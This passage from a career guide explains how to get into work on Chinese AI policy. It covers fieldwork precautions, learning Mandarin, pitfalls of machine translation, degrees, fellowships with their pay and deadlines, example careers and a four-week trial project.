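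An engineer who moves from a developer's Beijing office to its Singapore office can therefore take general skills and published methods. Taking unreleased code, or explaining a secret training method to foreign colleagues, could count as an unlicensed export. Before the move, the engineer should ask the employer in writing which projects fall under the list and who has registered any transfer. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, fears that broad definitions of national security will let officials skip even the limited protections in the rules. The CAC has replied that ordinary travellers have nothing to worry about, but that assurance may not cover engineers who train frontier models.

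### Precautions for fieldwork

The US-China Education Trust recommends that universities brief travellers on messaging apps, email, device security, limits on speech and approaches by Chinese intelligence agents. It also recommends having a trusted contact in China who can advise when conditions change. Many universities lend staff a clean laptop and phone for the trip to minimise what an inspection or theft would expose. Travellers should remove old interview notes, unpublished drafts and unneeded contacts before leaving, and change their passwords after the trip.

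A researcher should also leave an itinerary with their employer and agree on what colleagues will do if messages stop. Min Zin's family went 48 hours without knowing where he was. People who once held Chinese citizenship should enter on their current foreign passport and check that Chinese authorities consider their Chinese citizenship ended, because officials may otherwise refuse consular visits. Anyone who works on military AI or has been refused a visa has good reason to meet Chinese experts in another country.

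Protecting Chinese contacts takes more thought, since they may not be free to explain why a meeting is difficult. Researchers can let them choose the place and the means of communication, accept a refusal without asking for reasons, and assume that others can read WeChat messages. Spoken consent is often safer than a signed form. Researchers should use codes instead of names in their notes, store the key outside China, and leave out identifying details, such as a job title that only one person holds. They should never ask for internal reports, and should turn down unpublished documents even if a contact offers them. Contacts also need a chance to withdraw remarks before publication, because a remark that was harmless when they made it may be dangerous months later.

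## What should a person learn, and how do they get a first job?

Work on Chinese AI draws on Mandarin, Chinese politics and institutions, machine learning, and policy practice (how officials reach decisions and how to write for them). Hardly anyone is good at all four. A newcomer should aim to be strong in one, able to work in a second, and familiar enough with the others to notice when an answer sounds wrong.

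The levels in the table are judgements based on recent vacancies and the tasks involved. A person at "basic" level can follow a specialist's explanation. At "working" level, they can do the job alone and catch ordinary mistakes, and at "expert" level, colleagues rely on them for answers.

| First post | Mandarin | Chinese politics and institutions | Machine learning | Policy practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
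| Think-tank analyst of Chinese AI policy | Working, mainly reading | Working | Basic | Working |
| Translator or newsletter editor | Expert reading | Working | Basic | Basic |
| Government job that includes China | None to basic | Working | Basic | Working |
| Dialogue organiser | None for events; working for research | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Tester of Chinese models outside China | None to basic | Basic | Expert | Basic |
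| Researcher tracing chips and company owners | Working, mainly reading | Working | Basic, plus knowledge of chips | Working |
| Safety researcher at a Chinese developer | Working, including speech | Basic | Expert | None |

People can check how much they know fairly easily. Someone with a working knowledge of Chinese institutions can read a new document and say who issued it, whom it binds and who could punish a breach. Someone with a basic knowledge of machine learning can read a model's technical report and explain what each test measured. To progress from basic to working knowledge, they could download a small Qwen model, which runs on an ordinary laptop, write 50 test questions, and work out why rewording them changes the score.

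Policy practice is the hardest to learn alone, because students rarely see what happens to a memo after they hand it in. They can learn this better from a few months in a legislator's office than from another course.

An unusual combination of skills can make up for a lack of experience. Schneider gives the example of Justin Sherman, who wrote for major publications as a third-year university student because he could analyse technology in a way most think-tank writers couldn't.

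### How long Mandarin takes

A fluent English speaker needs about 18 months of full-time study to learn Chinese, compared with six months for a Western European language, according to 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*. The estimate comes from the US Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats and allows about 2,200 class hours for Mandarin and about 600 for French or Spanish. These estimates are for reaching "general professional proficiency" in speaking and reading, which is enough to discuss work with colleagues and read most of what they write.

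The State Department's 2,200-hour Chinese course lasts 88 weeks at 25 class hours a week. At ten hours a week, it would take more than four years, and at five, more than eight. These figures exclude homework and date from 2007 or earlier. They are based on diplomats who are paid to study, so someone learning alone after work should expect to need longer. Learners can save some time by skipping handwriting. 80,000 Hours doubts it is worth the effort, because phones and computers let people type Chinese by sound.

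Employers often state the level of Chinese they want as an HSK test level. In the older six-level version of the test, level 4 covers about 1,200 words, level 5 about 2,500 and level 6 about 5,000. Officially, a person who passes level 5 can read newspapers and give a full speech, though language teachers in Europe have rated the levels lower. China has been replacing this version with a nine-level one that requires more words for most levels, so an applicant should say which version they took.

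An HSK certificate may meet an employer's minimum, but it doesn't prove that someone can do the job. The advisory firm China Policy asks for "near-native-level Chinese" in its listing *analyst interns 2026-27 (remote)*, but sets the minimum at HSK 5, which is years short of near-native. The test also covers general Chinese, so someone who has passed level 5 may still have to look up 备案 (filing with a regulator), 算力 (computing power) and 对齐 (alignment). Learning the 300 most common terms from ten AI policy documents takes a few weeks and probably helps more with this work than the next HSK level.

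Starting Chinese early helps, since people have less time for languages as they get older. But learners shouldn't wait until their Chinese feels good enough. Schneider jokes that everyone in the field, including people who speak no Chinese, calls their own level the bare minimum.

### Has machine translation made Mandarin unnecessary?

Machine translation has made reading Chinese unnecessary for many jobs. A model tester can get a usable English version of a Chinese developer's documentation in seconds. Even CSET and IAPS don't expect new analysts to read Chinese unaided.

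Translation mistakes are most likely to matter in short, common words. Under China's drafting rules for standards, 应 marks a requirement and 宜 a recommendation. If a clause said that a provider 应 keep records of incidents and 宜 review them every month, the correct translation would be that the provider shall keep records and should review them. Translation software may well write "should" both times, because 应 often means "should" in ordinary Chinese. A company lawyer who relied on that version would think that keeping records was optional.

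Set phrases are also easy to misread in translation. In Chinese technology policy, 安全可控 often describes products the state can trust because they don't depend on foreign suppliers. Software may translate it as "safe and controllable", which sounds like a promise to prevent loss of control over AI. Even a correct translation can mislead. China's main rules for generative AI have bound companies since August 2023, but they are called "interim measures" (暂行办法), so someone new to Chinese law might take them for a trial that companies can ignore.

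These examples show mistakes that software can make, but nobody seems to have measured how often current software makes them in Chinese AI policy texts. An analyst with only intermediate Chinese can test a particular tool by checking how it translates 应 and 宜 in 20 clauses of a published standard. Better software has made pure translation less valuable, but it lets someone at HSK 4 or 5 who knows the field handle far more text than before.

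Translation software is less useful for talking to people. Many well-known Chinese AI researchers speak good English, but local officials and junior compliance staff often don't. A phone app can interpret, but some people will say less while it is running, and a human interpreter adds a third person to a private conversation. Putting interview notes into an online translator also sends them to another company's servers. An analyst who wants to build a network in China therefore still needs good spoken Mandarin.

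80,000 Hours suggests that the most influential paths require enough Chinese to write a newspaper article about biotechnology. That is a sensible goal for someone who wants to advise a government on what Chinese officials mean, but most of the first jobs in the table require much less.

### Degrees

A master's degree helps with entry-level policy jobs, mainly because so many other applicants have one. In 2022 Schneider thought the surest way into a Washington think tank was to get a master's at a university in the city and intern during term. He warned that graduates might still spend a long time as interns on $15 to $20 an hour (about $30,000 to $40,000 for a full year) without health insurance. Studying in Washington also does little to improve a person's Chinese.

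80,000 Hours advises students to choose the highest-ranked university they can get into, whether in China or the West, and to spend time in China some other way. It adds that economics and machine learning keep more careers open than area studies do. This is good advice for students who are unsure about the field, though a leading Chinese university is worth more to someone who wants to work in China.

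Funding for doctorates has become harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* paid tuition for five years plus $40,000 a year for living costs in the United States, Britain or Canada. Kristy Loke, one of the Asia Society authors, holds one of these fellowships at King's College London. The institute did not accept applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for a new round.

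### Entry programmes

Several fellowships pay people to try AI policy or safety research for a few months. GovAI runs them in London and Washington, and its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists China studies among the preferred backgrounds. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* has up to 45 places. MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley and London, looks for policy applicants with backgrounds in subjects including US-China relations.

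The Horizon Fellowship places people in American government offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Commerce Department, the Carnegie Endowment and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party among past hosts. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

Other programmes pay for time in China or for language study. Schwarzman Scholars is a one-year master's in global affairs at Tsinghua University that takes up to 200 people a year. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Chinese Language Fellowship Program (2026-2027)* pays for a year of intensive Chinese in Taiwan or China, but does not accept beginners. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Fellowship* trains people already at Oxford in US-China relations and AI.

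| Programme | Who can apply | Length and pay | Latest known deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman Scholars | Graduates aged 18 to 28 from any country | One year; full funding | Usually September, or May for Chinese applicants |
| Yenching Academy, Peking University | Graduates from any country | Master's in China studies; full scholarship | Usually early December |
| NBR Chinese Language Fellowship | US citizens and permanent residents with intermediate Chinese who are doing or planning a doctorate | One academic year; up to $40,000 or $50,000 | 16 February 2026 |
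| Boren Awards | US citizens | No awards for study in China at present | None for China |
| GovAI, London | People from any country | Three months; £12,000 in 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
| GovAI, Washington | People with the right to work in the US | Three months; $21,000 | 22 November 2026 |
| IAPS | People from most countries, but no work visas | Three months; $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | 27 September 2026 |
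| Oxford China Policy Lab | Oxford graduate students and affiliated researchers | Three months part-time; no pay listed | 15 November 2025 |
| MATS | People from any country, with visa support | 12 weeks; $19,200 plus housing, meals and travel | 6 September 2026 |
| Horizon Fellowship | In the 2025 round, US citizens, permanent residents and some foreign graduates | Six months at a salary of $78,000, or a year at $130,000 or more | 30 August 2026 |

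GovAI, IAPS, MATS and Horizon all took applications in the second half of 2026. There is no easily found announcement of a new round for the language fellowship or the Oxford programme, so applicants should ask whether one is planned before building a year around either. They should also check Yenching's dates, which can change.

Last year's application deadlines are a poor guide to this year's. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* closed on 1 March 2026, but the 2027 round closed on 22 November 2026, more than three months earlier in the cycle.

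Applying takes less time than many people expect. According to Ogar (2026), in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship 2027 (Fully-funded)*, the first stage at IAPS takes about 45 minutes and includes a written reply to a policy conversation and a timed reasoning test. GovAI pays candidates who reach its work test. MATS says it often accepts people who have applied several times, so one rejection isn't a good reason to give up.

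Only two of these organisations publish a success rate. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and Binghamton University says over 90% of Horizon alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The programmes produced these figures themselves, and they choose people who would probably have done well anyway. Neither figure shows how many alumni work on China.

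For someone who already has a plan for a new organisation, GovAI offers a salaried year as an "entrepreneur-in-residence", with $150,000 in seed funding from partners.

### Three careers

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* gives some idea of how people reach a fellowship. Of the 28 fellows, five mention study or work in China, Hong Kong or Taiwan, or research on those places, and only one mentions how well they know Chinese. The biographies don't include the reasons each person got their next post, so any link between one step and the next is an inference.

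Calvin Duff is the fellow who states his level of Chinese. He built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at a NASA research centre, then spent ten years in the British Foreign Office. As vice consul in Hong Kong he led reporting on national security trials, and he trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese, reaching the advanced C1 level. He then spent a winter at GovAI studying how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. He could hardly have done that project without reading Chinese, and it gave him something to show AI policy employers that his diplomatic career had not. The Foreign Office presumably paid for his language training, which a private student would have to pay for themselves.

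Ethan Chiu specialised in chips. For his undergraduate thesis, he did fieldwork on migrant workers in eight centres of the industry. He has worked on technology policy at the Pentagon and for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and he manages research on China and Taiwan at the Council on Foreign Relations while studying for a master's at Yale. His biography doesn't give the order of these jobs, but they all draw on his knowledge of chips. A student could copy this approach by choosing a thesis that a policy office would want to read.

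Ruiran Alba Su started with computer science, took a master's at Peking University, and went on to a doctorate at Oxford, where she works on using AI to verify scientific claims. The fellowship gave her policy experience, and she can still return to her technical career. It is too early to say whether she will work on China.

All three got into a competitive programme. Their steps can work, but readers can't judge the odds from these careers because such pages leave out people who took similar steps and failed.

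### A four-week test

Before paying for a degree or leaving a job, a person can spend about 40 hours and less than $50 trying the work.

In the first week, they choose a recent Chinese document on AI that no English newsletter has covered in detail. One of the standards for AI agents that TC260 planned in 2026 would work, once a draft is out for comment. They find out who wrote the document and whether it is binding, and read enough of it to write down one question that an official or a company might ask about it.

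The second week is for translation. About 1,500 characters is enough, taken mainly from clauses that create duties. A person who reads Chinese should translate the text before running it through software, then work out which version is right wherever the two differ. Someone without Chinese can compare two translation tools and pay a tutor to explain the differences. Schneider found good online tutors for under $10 an hour in 2022.

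In the third week, they write a two-page memo to a specific reader, such as an export-control official or the head of security at a company that uses Chinese models. They answer the question in the first paragraph, then give their evidence, state how sure they are, and recommend one action.

The last week is for getting criticism of the memo. Schneider advises people who approach an expert to read something the expert has written, refer to a specific point in it, and ask for no more than 20 or 30 minutes. It makes sense to write to five specialists, since most are busy and may not reply for reasons unrelated to the memo. The most useful questions to ask them are what is wrong with the memo and whether they would forward it to a colleague.

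The result is encouraging if the specialist corrects details but accepts the main conclusion and learns something from the project. It is also a good sign if the person read more Chinese documents than the project required.

A serious mistake in a first memo, such as treating a draft as law, is only weak evidence that someone is unsuited to analysis. They should correct it, then write a memo on a second document within three days, the turnaround some employers expect. Making the same kind of mistake again, or dreading the reading by the third week, counts against continuing as an analyst. Someone who dislikes this project might still enjoy testing models or organising dialogues.

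A good memo can serve as a writing sample, and several employers ask for something similar when they hire. But posts are scarce, so writing a good memo doesn't mean that anyone will pay for the next one.

### A student without Mandarin

A student should first choose a main subject that can lead to a job unrelated to China, such as computer science, statistics, economics or law, and then add a beginner's course in Chinese, which universities often offer at no extra cost. 80,000 Hours suggests studying in China for a month before deciding on a longer stay. A student who has skipped most of the Chinese classes after a year should drop the language and keep the main subject, having spent only a few hundred hours on Chinese.

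A student who enjoys learning Chinese can continue to an intermediate level and then study it full-time for a year. Three hundred hours with an online tutor would cost up to $3,000 at 2022 prices, while a full-time year abroad costs very roughly $15,000 to $40,000, including rent and fees. Americans planning a doctorate can apply to the National Bureau of Asian Research, and Taiwan offers many scholarships. CSAA's *2027 CIW China Studies Fellowship* describes a year-long programme in Suzhou for Australian graduates that includes a summer internship or research project. Applications for 2027 closed in July.

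Teaching English is another way to pay for a year in China. 80,000 Hours reports typical pay of $15,000 to $30,000 with accommodation, sometimes for only four hours of work a day, which leaves time to study. Teaching adds little to a CV, so one year is probably enough.

This route will probably take four to six years from the first lesson to a first analyst job. The fallback is an ordinary career in the main subject, and good Chinese may still help in trade, finance or law.

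### A China specialist without technical knowledge

A second degree is rarely necessary. Three to six months of evenings are enough to learn some Python and basic statistics, read several model reports closely, and run a small test on an open-weight model. Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English is a good first project for someone who knows official Chinese phrases. All of this can cost under $500.

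The next step is to publish two or three pieces that draw on both kinds of knowledge, such as an explanation of what a new Chinese standard would require an engineer to measure. The specialist can then apply to GovAI, or to IAPS, which expects no technical expertise. Horizon also runs a part-time remote programme from September to May for people changing careers, some of whom need money to cover three to 12 months between jobs, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

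A three-month fellowship is a risk for anyone who has to quit a job to take it. At IAPS, more than half of the last group of fellows extended their stay by four to 12 weeks, which suggests that many needed more time. It would be sensible to have savings for another three months before starting. China Policy offers internships to people with near-native Chinese, but they are unpaid and preferably last six months, so they suit someone who is still studying or has another income.

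Specialists who haven't found an AI job after a year of applying can look for work in trade compliance, corporate investigations, political-risk advice or journalism. Some of these jobs involve much the same work as AI jobs, such as tracing who owns a data centre's customers.

### A machine-learning researcher

A good first step for this person is to publish an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model within two or three months, ideally with a China specialist who can write the Chinese questions and check the answers. Computing time for a small model may cost a few hundred dollars. Learning advanced Mandarin is a worse first step because it would take more than a year of full-time work and few testing jobs require it.

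Meanwhile, the researcher can learn which Chinese agencies regulate what, and practise explaining a result in two pages to someone who has never trained a model. If that goes well, MATS and Horizon are natural next steps. MATS provides up to $16,000 a month for computing on its technical tracks, and grants extensions to over 80% of those who ask.

The main cost is lost salary. A researcher who earns $200,000 a year would make $50,000 in three months, so taking a MATS stipend of $19,200 means giving up about $31,000 before tax, less the value of free housing and meals. The loss is smaller at Horizon, which pays $130,000 to people with a doctorate or three years of experience.

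If the researcher finds policy work dull, they can return to engineering with a published evaluation that many AI companies would value. Someone who keeps needing Chinese can start lessons then, and will know what they want to read.

### A Chinese graduate

Graduates who grew up in China already know the language and usually understand the country's institutions better than any course could teach them. For posts abroad, they most often lack practice in English policy writing and the right to work. China Policy requires an overall IELTS score of at least 7.5 with 7.0 in writing, or a TOEFL score of at least 105 with 25 in writing, which is a useful target.

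The first decision is whether to work in China or abroad, because long study abroad can rule out some state-linked jobs in China. For a career in China, an internship at a developer, a university laboratory or Concordia AI is the cheapest way to try the work, and it may pay a little. For a career abroad, a graduate should try for a scholarship before paying for a master's, which in Britain often costs £40,000 or more including living expenses. According to 80,000 Hours, about four Rhodes scholars a year come from mainland China and one from Hong Kong, and the China Oxford Scholarship has up to 20 places.

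Applicants should use visa rules to decide which fellowships to try first. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* included sponsorship for a three-month British work visa, and MATS helps with American J-1 visas. IAPS allows remote work from many countries, but all fellows must get their own visas to attend the first two weeks in Washington. GovAI's Washington programme is open only to people with the right to work in the United States.

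Foreign graduates of American universities may have that right under Optional Practical Training (OPT), usually for one year, or three after a technical degree. Horizon accepted students on OPT in its 2025 round, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, but applicants should ask whether it still does. Schneider thinks it is much easier to persuade an employer with three years of OPT than with one, but doubts that even three years on a junior think-tank salary would repay the cost of a master's without a scholarship. He also found that policy organisations almost never sponsor visas. A graduate who needs one should therefore choose a degree that also leads to work in engineering, data science or law, and apply for those jobs at the same time as policy posts instead of waiting until the visa is about to run out.
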